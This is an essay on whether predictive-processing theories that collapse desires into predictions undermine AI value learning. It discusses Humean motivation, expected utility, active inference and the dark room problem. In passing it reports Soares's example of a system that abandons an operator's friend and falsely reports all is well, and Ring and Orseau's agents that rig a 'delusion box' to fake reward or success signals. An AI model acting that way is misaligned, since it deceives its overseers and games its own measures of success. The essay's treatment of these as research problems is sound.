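# What collapsing desires into predictions would mean for learning human goals

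## What do theories of value learning and of the predictive brain say about goals?

Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make machines infer what people want and act on it. Most of this work adopts the old assumption that a person has beliefs about how things are and separate desires about how things should be. Predictive processing, a theory in neuroscience and the philosophy of mind, puts that assumption in doubt. It holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the mismatch between prediction and input. Some of its best-known defenders think a desire is a prediction that does not yield to contrary evidence. If they are right, people may have no desires separate from their beliefs for a machine to learn.

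### Beliefs and desires

Ruth is about to go for a long walk and reaches for an umbrella. The everyday explanation is that she thinks it may rain and wants to stay dry. It needs both the belief and the desire, because someone who expects sunshine has no reason to carry an umbrella, and neither does someone who enjoys getting soaked.

Philosophers call the general version of this the Humean theory of motivation, after David Hume. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum summarize it as the claims that explaining purposeful action requires both a belief and a desire, that desires do not reduce to beliefs, and that only desires motivate. On this view, Ruth could be certain of a downpour and still have no reason to move if she did not mind getting wet.

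The modern form of the theory owes most to Donald Davidson's 1963 essay on reasons and causes. According to *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”* (Speaks, 2004), the theory holds that a person's primary reason for acting always consists of a "pro-attitude" and a belief, which together cause the action. Pro-attitudes include wants, approval, preferences and the judgment that something is one's duty. The causal part matters because Ruth may have several reasons that would justify taking the umbrella (perhaps she also likes how it looks), but only the one that caused her to take it explains what she did.

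The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the most widely held account of desire, which is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Because this definition includes belief, the same desire can produce quite different behaviour. A woman who craves a mango will go to the fridge or to the shop depending on where she thinks the mangoes are.

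Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list doesn't match the purchases, the man has made a mistake in his shopping, but if the detective's record doesn't match them, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the record because a mismatch calls for changing the mind to fit the world, while a desire is like the list because a mismatch calls for changing the world.

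Michael Smith, a defender of the Humean theory, tried to turn this metaphor into a definition. On his definition, a belief that something is true tends to disappear when the person perceives otherwise, while a desire for it to be true tends to endure and disposes the person to make it true. When drops land on Ruth's face, she stops believing that the sky is clear but still wants to be dry.

Sobel and Copp (2001) argue in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* that the definition fails. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road still believes the road is dry, so a belief can survive a contrary perception. A fair-weather fan stops wanting a team to win once it starts losing, so a desire can fail to survive one. The definition could require that the person accept the perception as accurate, but accepting a perception is already a kind of believing,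 so the definition would be circular. These problems show that persistence despite contrary evidence is an unreliable test for telling desires from beliefs, though not that the two are the same. Predictive theories use this same persistence to build a desire out of a prediction.

### Expected utility and value learning

Decision theory puts numbers on the two halves. A probability says how likely an outcome is, and a utility says how good it is for the person. The expected utility of an act A is the sum, over all outcomes o, of one times the other:

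EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* also uses an umbrella as its example. Suppose Ruth puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Being dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5 to her, being wet is worth 0, and being dry with her hands free is worth 10.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
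| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 |

She should take the umbrella. If the utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead, the order of the three outcomes would be the same, but taking the umbrella would score 4 and leaving it would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. Utilities therefore represent how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better.

A change of belief can also change the choice. With the original utilities, Ruth does better to leave the umbrella once she thinks the chance of rain is below one half. A neighbour who sees her walk out without an umbrella cannot tell from that alone whether she minds rain less than other people do or thinks it less likely.

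Value learning is, roughly, the attempt to estimate the U in this formula. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a system that builds a causal model of the world from data, uses it to work out which outcomes its actions could produce, and rates those outcomes by a separate method. Labelled examples then adjust the ratings. In a more ambitious design, the system identifies the part of its world model that represents its human operator and applies explicit rules to extract that person's preferences. Daniel Dewey's 2011 proposal, summarised in LessWrong's *Value Learning*, gives the machine a pool of possible utility functions. Each has a probability that depends on what the machine has observed, and the machine chooses actions by their expected value across the pool.

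The best-known technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function (the step-by-step version of a utility function) from observed behaviour. Standard versions assume that the person acts nearly optimally. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption to cover people who are still finding out what is good for them, such as a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. Its mathematics still treats the true reward function and the rule by which actions change the world as separate. The paper also points out that a similar approach is used to train language models on human preferences, so the assumption that the two are separate extends well beyond a niche method.

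A good reason to keep desires separate from beliefs is that people are often wrong about the world. In an example from Soares, an operator's friend needs to go into hiding. The system could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend what this saves on making the operator's life nicer, and report that all is well. An operator who trusts the report might well prefer the second option, but almost nobody who knew the facts would. A system that learns from the operator's reactions without accounting for the operator's beliefs will therefore learn the wrong goal. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, lists earlier attempts to infer a person's reward function together with their possibly mistaken beliefs about how the world works.

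*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in. The split between beliefs and desires is probably an unexamined assumption in most of this work.

### The predictive brain

The second picture starts from perception. Yon, Heyes and Press describe it clearly in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, though they criticize its more radical form. The brain has a generative model, an internal model of the world that predicts sensory signals. Higher areas of the cortex send predictions down to lower areas, which send back the prediction error, the difference between the predicted signal and the actual one.

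What happens next depends on two quantities. A prior is a probability distribution held before the current evidence comes in. Precision is the inverse of variance, and it sets how much weight a prediction or a signal gets when the two conflict. In the simplest case, with bell-shaped distributions, the updated estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = (prior precision × predicted value + signal precision × signalled value) ÷ (prior precision + signal precision)

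Suppose Ruth expects 2 millimetres of rain, then looks up at a sky that suggests 10. If her prior and the look of the sky are equally precise, she ends up expecting 6. If the prior is three times as precise, she ends up at 4, and if the sky is three times as precise, at 8. Because only the ratio of the two precisions matters, Yon and colleagues call precision zero-sum, meaning that more weight on the prediction is less weight on the evidence.

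The theory covers action as well as belief because the brain can get rid of a prediction error in two ways. It can revise the prediction to match the world, or it can move the body to make the prediction come true. Suppose Ruth's brain predicts dry skin, and the first drops of rain land on her. She can conclude that she is getting wet, or she can put up the umbrella. According to the theory, she revises the prediction when the evidence has the higher precision and acts when the prediction does.

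Writers use three names for these ideas, often loosely. Predictive processing is the account of perception, though many philosophers use the term for action as well. Active inference extends the account to action. The free energy principle is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's much more general claim that any system that keeps itself in existence can be described as minimising a bound on surprise. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, defines each as a generalisation of the one before. The free energy principle is supposed to apply to bacteria and birch trees as well as to brains, so it can hardly settle by itself whether people have desires.

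### A strong claim and a weak claim

The strong claim is that there are no separate desires, only predictions. Sander Van de Cruys, Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark wrote in 2020, in a passage that Yon and colleagues quote, that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". On this view, a hungry rat expects not to be hungry later, so it expects to press the lever, and that expectation makes it press. Defenders call this a "desert landscape", meaning a view of the mind without goals, drives or rewards.

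In Clark's own version, as Junker and colleagues report it, a person who wants something predicts that they are already in the desired state. The prediction is false at first, so it produces an error, which the person removes by acting. The prediction's precision determines how strongly the person wants the thing. This report calls such a prediction an optimistic prior.

The strong claim preserves direction of fit, the distinction between states that change to match the world and states that lead us to change the world to match them, but it treats both as predictions. Yon and colleagues point out that a prediction precise enough to work as a desire is, for that very reason, insensitive to evidence, so it cannot also track how things are. Other critics ask why a creature built this way would not retreat to a dark room, where its predictions would never fail.

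The weak claim is that goals can be written as probability distributions. Newer active inference models give the agent a preference distribution, often written C, which assigns high probability to the outcomes the agent favours. The agent also keeps its ordinary beliefs, and it scores plans by their expected free energy, which combines distance from the preferred outcomes with expected uncertainty. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, state that this preserves the classical structure of belief and desire, since an agent can believe it is in one state while desiring an outcome that has not happened yet. Friston co-wrote both that paper and the 2020 statement.

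Ruth's utilities can be translated into C with little change. If C is proportional to e raised to the power of each utility, her values of 10, 5 and 0 give about 99.3% to being dry with free hands, 0.7% to being dry with an umbrella, and almost nothing to being wet. C is used to score plans. It would be absurd as a weather forecast, because Ruth thinks that rain is more likely than not. The average logarithm of C, weighted by what Ruth actually expects, is about −5.0 for taking the umbrella and −6.0 for leaving it. The expected utilities of the two plans have the same order and the same gap of one.

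Halving all three utilities leaves her choice unchanged but lowers the 99.3% to about 92%. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) describes this kind of difference as one between soft and hard goals, which differ in how strongly the agent wants to reach them. The only real addition to expected utility is the uncertainty term, which raises a plan's score for what the agent would learn from it.

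Junker and colleagues call the two versions "optimistic" and "preference" predictive processing, and they complain that researchers keep conflating them. This confusion is a problem for anyone who wants a machine to learn human goals. If only the weak claim is true, C is close to a utility function in different notation, and a value learner can keep estimating C while treating the person's beliefs separately.

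Under the strong claim, it is not obvious where to look for a person's goals. Suppose rain is likely this afternoon, and a machine's model of Ruth contains a firm prediction that she will be dry. If that is a forecast, it is probably wrong, and a helpful machine should tell her about the rain. If it is a goal, the machine should hand her an umbrella. A machine that mistakes goals for errors will try to talk people out of what they want, while the opposite confusion will lead it to help them act on their mistakes.

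*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes a person who values smoking only because of a false belief that it does little harm. Should an AI help with what this person wants now, or with what the person would want with accurate beliefs? The question is hard even for a Humean, but it assumes that someone could correct the false belief, leave everything else in place, and see which wants remain. If wants are themselves predictions, it is unclear which ones the AI should correct.

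## How could a prediction do the work of a desire?

Most predictions, such as a forecast of rain, do nothing to bring about what they predict. Defenders of the strong claim start from an exception, the brain's predictions about the position of its own body, because circuits in the spinal cord could turn those predictions into movement.

### From prediction to movement

Proprioception is the sense of where one's limbs are and how they are moving. Much of it comes from stretch receptors inside the muscles. When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, the thigh muscle suddenly lengthens, its receptors fire, and neurons in the spinal cord make the muscle contract until the receptors return to their earlier state. This loop, called a reflex arc, works rather like a thermostat.

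A thermostat switches on the heating if the room cools, but also if someone turns up the dial. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, propose that voluntary movement works by turning up the dial. Suppose Ruth raises her arm to hold up her umbrella:

1. Her motor cortex sends down a prediction of the signals her arm muscles would produce if the arm were already raised.
2. Her spinal cord compares this prediction with the actual signals. The arm is still down, so there is an error.
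3. The error drives the motor neurons, which contract the muscles.
4. As the arm rises, the signals approach the prediction, and the drive fades to zero.

Because the movement removes the error, little of it reaches the cortex to correct the prediction. Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025), in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, add that the prediction's precision sets the gain of the reflex, which is how strongly the muscle responds to an error of a given size. They infer that the pathways from the cortex to the spinal cord normally turn the gain down, because strokes that damage these pathways leave patients with abnormally brisk reflexes.

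Adams and colleagues call the signal from the cortex a prediction because they think it specifies the sensations a movement should produce. A command would instead specify which muscles to contract and by how much. Moving the arm to the same place from different starting points takes different contractions, so a signal that specifies the resulting sensations should affect the muscles differently depending on where the arm is. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano found something like this in monkeys. Stimulating one point in the motor cortex activated either the biceps or the triceps, depending on how bent the arm was, and half a second of stimulation moved the arm to the same location wherever it started. Adams and colleagues cite this as support for their view, though they acknowledge that the stimulation was unnatural and that other researchers dispute what it shows.

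The proposal is also simpler than standard theories of motor control, in which the brain uses an inverse model to work out the muscle commands that would achieve a goal and a forward model to predict what those commands will do. Active inference needs only the forward model because the reflexes turn its predictions into movement.

All this is decent evidence that the brain sends the spinal cord a set point, but weaker evidence that the set point is a prediction. The older threshold control theory relies on much the same reflexes but treats the brain's signal as a setting, the position at which a muscle starts to work. This setting isn't a prediction that the arm is already there, just as setting a thermostat to 20 degrees isn't a prediction that the room is already at 20 degrees. Even *Reflections on agranular architecture*, which applies the predictive account to the motor cortex, suggests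 "intentions" as a better name than "commands" for these signals.

Ouija boards may offer the best support for the word "prediction". According to ideomotor theory, which Parr and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their own, people who strongly expect the pointer to move will push it without meaning to. So expectation can sometimes produce movement without any obvious desire, but that doesn't show that all movement starts this way. One can also accept the predictive account of perception and reject this account of action, a position Vance (2017) develops in *Action Prevents Error*.

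### A stubborn prediction in numbers

The same idea extends from limbs to the state of the whole body. Junker and colleagues give a body temperature of around 37°C as an example of an optimistic prior. Suppose Ruth's brain predicts 37 degrees and her body reports 36. If the prediction has a precision of 100 and the reading has a precision of 1, the weighted average is

(100 × 37 + 1 × 36) ÷ 101 = 36.99

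The prediction has barely moved. A gap of 0.99 degrees remains between the estimate and the reading, and Ruth can close it only by warming up, perhaps by shivering or putting on a coat. With the precisions swapped, the estimate is

(1 × 37 + 100 × 36) ÷ 101 = 36.01

Ruth's brain has now dropped its earlier prediction and estimates that she is cold. If it uses this estimate as its next prediction, it has almost no error left to act on.

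On the predictive account, Ruth puts on a coat because her brain wrongly estimates that she is already warm. This is a strange way to be motivated, because a more accurate estimate would give her less reason to act. On the Humean account, she can believe that she is at 36 degrees and want to be at 37.

The prediction also has to be kept from drifting toward the readings. If each estimate becomes the next prediction, and every reading counts as fresh evidence, then a hundred readings of 36 will pull the estimate down to 36.5. Either the coat has to work quickly or something has to keep restoring the prediction, in which case we also need to explain how the prediction could ever change when it should.

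### An agent that learns to expect success

*Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) tested whether expectation alone could produce goal-directed behaviour. It used the mountain-car problem, a standard test for systems that learn from rewards. A car has to park at the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. It must first back up the opposite slope, away from the goal, to gain momentum.

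Friston and his co-authors gave their agent no rewards. They first added artificial forces to the landscape and tuned them so that the car would back away, gather speed and settle at the top by itself. The agent then went through 16 trials, each with a random push, while its ability to act was switched off. It learned how the car moved under these forces and came to expect that they would carry the car to the top.

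For the test, the researchers removed the artificial forces, switched off further learning and let the agent act. The car still backed up the opposite slope, climbed the hill and used a little force to stay there. Whenever its motion differed from what the agent expected, the error drove the engine. A simulated wind had hardly any effect because the agent's actions cancelled it out, and the agent never perceived the wind.

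The researchers then lowered the precision of the learned expectations. At first the car rocked back and forth cautiously until it had more than enough momentum. At lower precision it kept repeating the same movements at the bottom of the hill, and finally it stopped moving against gravity. The paper likens this decline to the loss of movement in Parkinson's disease and suggests that the brain chemical dopamine may encode precision.

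The simulation shows that an agent can pursue a goal, and even take a detour to reach it, without representing anything as good. But the researchers chose the hilltop and trained the agent in a world whose forces led it there. They acknowledge that "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent". Learning was then switched off, so the agent could not discover that those forces were gone. A later mountain-car agent, in *Simulating Active Inference Processes by Message Passing*, works out the detour for itself, but it has to be given the goal at the start.

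The trained agent stores its goal as a false belief about physics. Its model of the world includes forces that don't exist, and if someone corrected this mistake, the car would stay at the bottom of the hill.

### From muscles to ambitions

Clark argues in *Beyond desire?* (2019) that a desire, such as wanting to stay dry or to finish a degree, is a web of prior beliefs. The desire is not itself a prediction about muscles, but its beliefs shape more specific predictions, some of which can cause action. Ruth's web might run from a standing expectation that her walks are comfortable, through an expectation that she will be dry this afternoon, to a prediction of how an umbrella handle will feel in her hand. Only predictions like the last one engage a reflex.

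How does her brain get from "dry" to "umbrella"? Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, appeal to planning as inference, in which the brain assumes that the favourable outcome has happened and infers which behaviour would have produced it. Suppose Ruth is certain to stay dry with the umbrella, has a 0.4 chance of staying dry without it, and starts with no leaning either way. By Bayes' rule,

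P(umbrella, given dry) = (0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.71

Assuming that she will be dry therefore makes taking the umbrella the more likely plan, even though the formula contains no utility. The 0.4 is a forecast based on the weather, but the assumption that she will be dry is not. The calculation works only if the brain treats the two differently, and newer models make this difference explicit with a separate preference distribution.

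The theory also has to explain why some predictions become stubborn enough to act on. Van de Cruys and colleagues describe several routes:

- **Innate set points.** Some predictions about the body are precise from birth. An animal goes on expecting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine, which keeps it foraging.
- **Habit.** Repeating an action makes the prediction of doing it more precise.
- **Social learning.** Children take on goals and expectations from parents and peers.
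- **Progress.** People adopt a goal more readily when they are reducing error faster than they expected.

These predictions have no fixed ranking. In a hunger striker, an ideological expectation temporarily has more precision than the body's prediction of being fed. Precision can also fall. A child who sees herself as brilliant at maths but keeps doing badly may lower her expectations, so that what had worked as a goal becomes an ordinary belief about her ability.

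Other defenders give feelings a larger role. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, call the predictions that take priority "first priors" and argue that affect (roughly, how well or badly things feel) helps shift precision from one prediction to another as circumstances change. The preprint *Born to Act* similarly defines desire as an inference from the agent's feelings to the precision of its plans for action.

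The explanation is most convincing for blood sugar. Evolution could fix that prediction without anyone wanting anything, since animals that failed to maintain their blood sugar would have died. It is much less convincing for the hunger striker. A Humean would say she cares more about her cause than about food. The predictive theorist says her ideological expectation has become more precise, but unless we can measure that precision independently, "precision" may just be another name for how much she cares.

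Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, make a similar objection to the word "optimistic". A feast with friends is an optimistic prediction for one person, while an ascetic's might be a day of solitary meditation. They argue that each prediction is optimistic because the person wants it to come true. Defenders can answer that "optimistic" is only a label, and that an organism's biology and learning history determine which predictions are precise. That would avoid the circularity, but defenders have not yet explained the ascetic's prediction this way.

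### Expecting what one dreads

People also make confident predictions that they hope are wrong. In Sun and Firestone's example, a woman going out for the night knows from experience that she will probably drink too much, so she takes less cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. If people act to make their confident predictions come true, her prediction should make her drink more, and her friends, who now expect her to overdo it, should buy her rounds to avoid being surprised. Expecting a stock-market crash should likewise make people try to cause one.

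Sun and Firestone consider two replies. One is that the woman may not really predict that she will drink too much, but then people must be remarkably ignorant of their own predictions. The other is that she might really predict that she will either drink too much or take steps to prevent it. That prediction would fit almost anything she did, and it doesn't explain the stock market case, where most pessimists take no steps.

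A better reply starts from the reflex arc. Clark (2017), in *A nice surprise?*, holds that only some predictions bring about action, namely predictions of the bodily sensations that the action would produce. An investor's forecast of a crash contains no precise prediction about the investor's arms, so there is nothing for a reflex to fulfil. This explains why expecting a crash, or expecting one's favoured candidate to lose an election, does not make a person act to bring it about.

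The drinker is a harder case because she is predicting her own behaviour, and drinking involves lifting a glass. A defender can say that a vague forecast about the whole evening doesn't specify any particular movement. Higher-level predictions could also determine whether she responds to an error by acting or by updating her prediction, as *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain* (Dewhurst, 2017) describes. She could then predict in general that she will drink too much, while her brain predicts, precisely and at the right moment, that her hand won't lift the glass.

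That is coherent, but it separates confidence from motivation. Suppose she is 90% sure that she will drink too much. The prediction she doubts, that she won't, must then drive her actions more strongly than the one she is surer of. So precision, in the sense that matters for action, can't measure how sure she is. The theory ends up with some predictions that track what is likely and others that move the body, which is very close to having beliefs and desires. A defender can still say that both are kinds of prediction, but it is hard to maintain that there is no essential difference between them.

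### Acting and perceiving at once

Yon and colleagues find the same problem in a simple action like reaching for a mug. One state cannot represent both that a person's hand is by their side and that they want it to be on the mug. If the brain moves the hand by predicting that it is already on the mug, signals from the arm will contradict the prediction and could correct it. In the theory, the brain therefore turns down the precision of these signals until the movement is done. Yet people can monitor their movements and adjust when something disturbs a reach halfway through, which they could hardly do if they had stopped perceiving the hand.

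The best reply is that the brain predicts a path, not just an endpoint. According to Adams and colleagues, the descending signals specify the whole course of a movement, including its speed and acceleration. At each moment the brain only has to predict a position slightly ahead of the hand's real one, so it never has to predict that the hand is on the mug while it is still by the person's side. Vision can meanwhile show where the hand is and prompt a new path. Parr and colleagues describe patients with damaged proprioceptive nerves whose outstretched limbs start to drift when they close their eyes, which suggests vision can help control a limb when signals from the muscles are poor.

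This reply probably answers the objection about reaching, but it does so by giving a higher level of the brain information about both where the hand is and where it is going. Yon and his co-authors already accept that some levels may not distinguish beliefs from desires. They deny that every level could lack the distinction, and the reply gives no reason to think they are wrong.

They also point to people with drug addictions who expect a drug to be unrewarding but still feel a strong compulsion to take it, and to people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who feel urges to do things they believe will have no effect. The predictive theory might explain part of the addiction case. If repetition alone makes the prediction of an action more precise, years of drug use could produce a strong prediction of taking the drug, however little pleasure the person expects. But the person's brain must also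 contain the accurate prediction that the drug will disappoint, and that prediction does not stop them from taking it.

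## Why would an agent that avoids surprise ever leave a dark room?

If predictions can replace desires, a creature needs only one basic aim, to reduce its prediction error. The best-known objection is that such a creature should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing happens there for it to predict wrongly. People don't behave like this. Sun and Firestone point out in *The Dark Room Problem* that a few hours in such a room would bore most of us and days or weeks would be unbearable.

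Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, traces the idea to David Mumford, who suggested in 1992 that the cortex strives for a kind of Nirvana in which nothing surprises it. Mumford meant this as an observation, but critics have since made it the main argument that a mind needs desires as well as predictions.

"Surprise" has a technical meaning here. It measures how improbable a sensation is under the creature's model of the world:

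surprise = −log₂ P(sensation, given the model)

A sensation has 0 bits of surprise if the model gives it a probability of 1, 1 bit if the probability is 1/2, and 2 bits if it is 1/4. Free energy is an upper bound on surprise, so a creature that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low.

Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, divides the dark room objection into three worries. If the creature does not seek the dark room, which surroundings does it seek, and what determines this? Why do people play and explore so much more than avoiding error seems to require? If the theory can answer both questions for any creature, does it still have empirical content?

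### Creatures that don't expect the dark

The standard answer comes from *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), a written conversation in which Friston argues that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as its input. The signals in a dark room have low entropy, meaning they vary little. But a creature that expects a varied world will still find them surprising, as a football fan would be surprised to find the stadium empty.

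Suppose there are four equally common kinds of outdoor scene. Suppose also that Ruth's brain expects darkness 1% of the time and splits the other 99% evenly among the scenes, while a cave animal's brain expects darkness 96% of the time and each scene 1% of the time.

| | Dark room | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the signals | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Ruth's average surprise | 6.6 bits | 2.0 bits |
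| Cave animal's average surprise | 0.06 bits | 6.6 bits |

Ruth's own surprise is lower outdoors, so she should leave, while the cave animal should stay. Friston notes that animals adapted to caves do exist. The objection is based only on the top row, where the room seems ideal. In *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013) therefore call the dark room problem a misapprehension about the word "surprise".

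I think this is too quick, because it works only as long as Ruth's expectations stay the same.

 

Suppose her brain learns from experience, and her starting expectations count for as much as 100 past observations, one of them dark. After 900 more observations of darkness, she expects it 901 times in 1,000. Her surprise at the dark room has fallen to 0.15 bits and her surprise at the outdoors has risen to 5.3 bits, so she now avoids surprise by staying. She will leave only if some of her predictions stay fixed despite this experience.

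Hunger alone doesn't explain why the agent would leave. In a passage that Sun and Firestone quote, Klein imagines lying with his eyes shut and predicting his hunger signals perfectly well: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". Hunger produces a lasting prediction error only if the brain keeps predicting a full stomach despite what it has learned about the room.

Sims argues that animals can't learn all of these stubborn predictions from their surroundings, because different species share the same surroundings and seek different things. Some must be innate. But if an innate prediction is just another belief in the brain, it should change when the evidence goes against it. Sims prefers to solve this problem by extending the theory beyond the brain, to the whole body and to evolution. For instance, some bacteria photosynthesise by day and fix nitrogen by night, and an internal clock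 keeps the two processes apart. Light can reset the clock, but the clock keeps a rhythm of roughly 24 hours even without outside cues. Sims treats this rhythm as a prior that evolved by natural selection and is built into the bacterium's chemistry.

This is a plausible source of stubbornness. It also leaves "prediction" with very little meaning, since a chemical clock can keep time without expecting anything.

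Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw raised a related problem. If people avoid surprise, someone who has been poor all her life should seemingly refuse a winning lottery ticket, since wealth would be so unusual for her. Sims replies that she would take it because of a deeper prediction that she will have food and resources. That is plausible, but this deeper prediction can't come from what has usually happened to her. Sims acknowledges that the deeper such beliefs lie, the more they look like states with high utility.

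### Optimism and the comfortable room

Van de Cruys and colleagues endorse these stubborn predictions and call them optimistic. They offer some evidence that optimism has effects. People who confidently expect a treatment to relieve their pain often feel relief. The effect reaches the spinal cord, and experimenters can change its size by changing how confident people are. Clinical depression seems to go with both greater realism and less motivation.

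The placebo effect and the link between depression and low expectations are only weak evidence that predictions can motivate action. The placebo effect shows that expecting relief can change how the body responds to pain, but not that a prediction can make someone leave a dark room to look for food. Depression could also cause the low expectations, since a person who has stopped pursuing things has good reason to expect less.

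Sun and Firestone respond by imagining a Homeostatic Room, which has a thermostat, an intravenous drip with the right balance of nutrients, and whatever else the body needs. Every prediction about the body comes true there, yet most people would still want to leave. A defender can add optimistic predictions about seeing friends and going on hikes, but then the list of predictions grows to match the list of things people want.

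Even some defenders of the theory dislike this answer. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* points out that an agent that looked for a dark room would also count as "optimistic", because it would be expecting its characteristic state. So optimism can't distinguish agents that leave from agents that stay.

### Curiosity

*Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) instead argues that leaving the room increases error now, but what the agent learns outside will help it make fewer errors later. An agent that minimises expected free energy over a whole sequence of actions therefore counts information gain, which is how much it expects a plan to change its beliefs, in that plan's favour.

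Suppose Ruth is sitting in a dark room and thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely. Looking out of the window would settle the question and gain her 1 bit of information, while staying in her chair would gain her nothing. If the two plans are otherwise equal, she will look. After that, she would learn little more by looking again, at least until the weather changes.

This explains some exploration well, but people also enjoy things that teach them very little. Sun and Firestone mention replaying a favourite song and a terminally ill patient who takes a long-awaited trip. The patient has little time left to benefit from better predictions. Sun and Firestone also complain that Seth and his co-authors never specify whether "the long run" means a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. Seth and his co-authors concede that their approach may not explain the details of riding rollercoasters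 or reading poetry.

Looking ahead doesn't guarantee curiosity, either. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an artificial agent that can prefer whatever its world model is most certain about. If this agent minimised expected free energy in the conventional way, it would choose the actions that taught it least and stay in the most predictable part of its environment. Its designers make it curious by changing a scaling parameter during an exploratory phase, so that it favours actions that should improve its model.

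Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, make the same choice visible by comparing idealised agents with different utility functions. Their prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 otherwise. Their knowledge-seeking agent has the utility

u(h) = −ρ(h)

where h is the agent's history of actions and observations and ρ(h) is the probability that its prior beliefs gave to that history. It does best when its observations are ones it thought unlikely, because these rule out the most hypotheses about the world.

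Both agents have a "delusion box", which lets them replace their observations with anything they like. Ring and Orseau argue that the prediction-seeker will program the box to produce an easily predictable sequence and ignore the world from then on, in effect building its own dark room. The knowledge-seeker won't use the box consistently, because it can learn little about the world outside from signals it programmed itself.

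Agents with ordinary goals will use the box too. An agent that seeks reward will program the box to deliver the maximum reward. If it earns an average of 0.5 without the box, it will start doing this by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent with a fixed goal will use the box to fake the observations that signal success. The dark room is therefore one case of a wider problem, which can arise whenever an agent's aim concerns its own inputs.

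A knowledge-seeking agent can also get stuck. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demo of such agents, placed a tile that emitted random signals next to their starting point. Agents that sought high-entropy signals stopped exploring and kept watching the noise. An agent that sought information gain explored normally, because random noise would never change its beliefs about the world. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) draws the same distinction. The curiosity that Seth and his co-authors describe is of the information-gain type, so it should not leave an agent stuck watching noise.

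Clark argues that an agent driven to keep learning would still fall into other traps like the dark room. He imagines one agent that endlessly arranges coloured tiles into larger patterns and learns to predict each one, and another that sits in a dark room with a screen that supplies puzzles of just the right difficulty. Both keep learning, but their lives are very limited. Clark thinks some such trap exists for any goal stated purely in terms of information. In his view, people avoid these traps because their bodies keep them fed and their cultures keep giving them new music, games and theories to master. He accepts that history and culture then explain most of what people pursue.

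### Does the theory rule anything out?

Thornton argues that if an agent measures surprise from raw signals alone, the theory implies that it will behave very stupidly. If we can instead give the agent any model we like, the dark room problem disappears, but the theory becomes true by definition and loses its empirical content. Clark cites a 1981 proof by L. Brown that any behaviour is optimal under some set of priors.

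In their dialogue, Friston accepts part of this. He says dark-room agents can exist only if they can survive in dark rooms, and that "the tautology here is deliberate". He compares it to natural selection, in which the fit survive and we recognise them as fit because they survived. He adds that for any environment one model has the lowest free energy, so the choice of model isn't arbitrary. Clark replies that many different animals share a wood, and he can't see what it would mean for one of them to be the best.

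Klein doubts the comparison with natural selection because an animal can exist without being well adapted. A change in the environment could make it sterile without killing it, and evolution depends on reproduction as well as survival.

Sun and Firestone compare the theory to behaviourism, the view that reinforcement explains all behaviour. When Noam Chomsky asked why people talk to themselves with nobody to reward them, B. F. Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky objected that this was either false or so flexible that it could explain anything. Sun and Firestone think the explanation "we give to charity because we predict that we will do good deeds" has the same fault.

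Seth and colleagues reply that the free energy principle is a framework, which we should judge by the testable models it produces, such as models of eye movements. This is a reasonable defence of the research programme, but it gives up the claim to have already explained motivation. Van de Cruys and colleagues make a bolder claim in their reply: once we specify an organism's body, niche and initial expectations, all its behaviour must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. They add that "we give to charity because we want to" is no less circular than an explanation based on minimising error.

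They are right about the circularity, since "she wanted to" explains little unless we have other evidence of what she wanted. Their bold claim could be properly tested if someone wrote down a person's priors in advance and used them to predict what the person would do. But their reply doesn't say how to find those priors without first watching the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

### What an error signal can carry

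Klein concludes that the proposed solutions either don't fit the evidence or are computationally intractable, meaning that the calculations would take far too long for any real brain. He thinks the free energy principle might avoid these objections, but only as an idealisation that is literally false, like a frictionless plane in physics.

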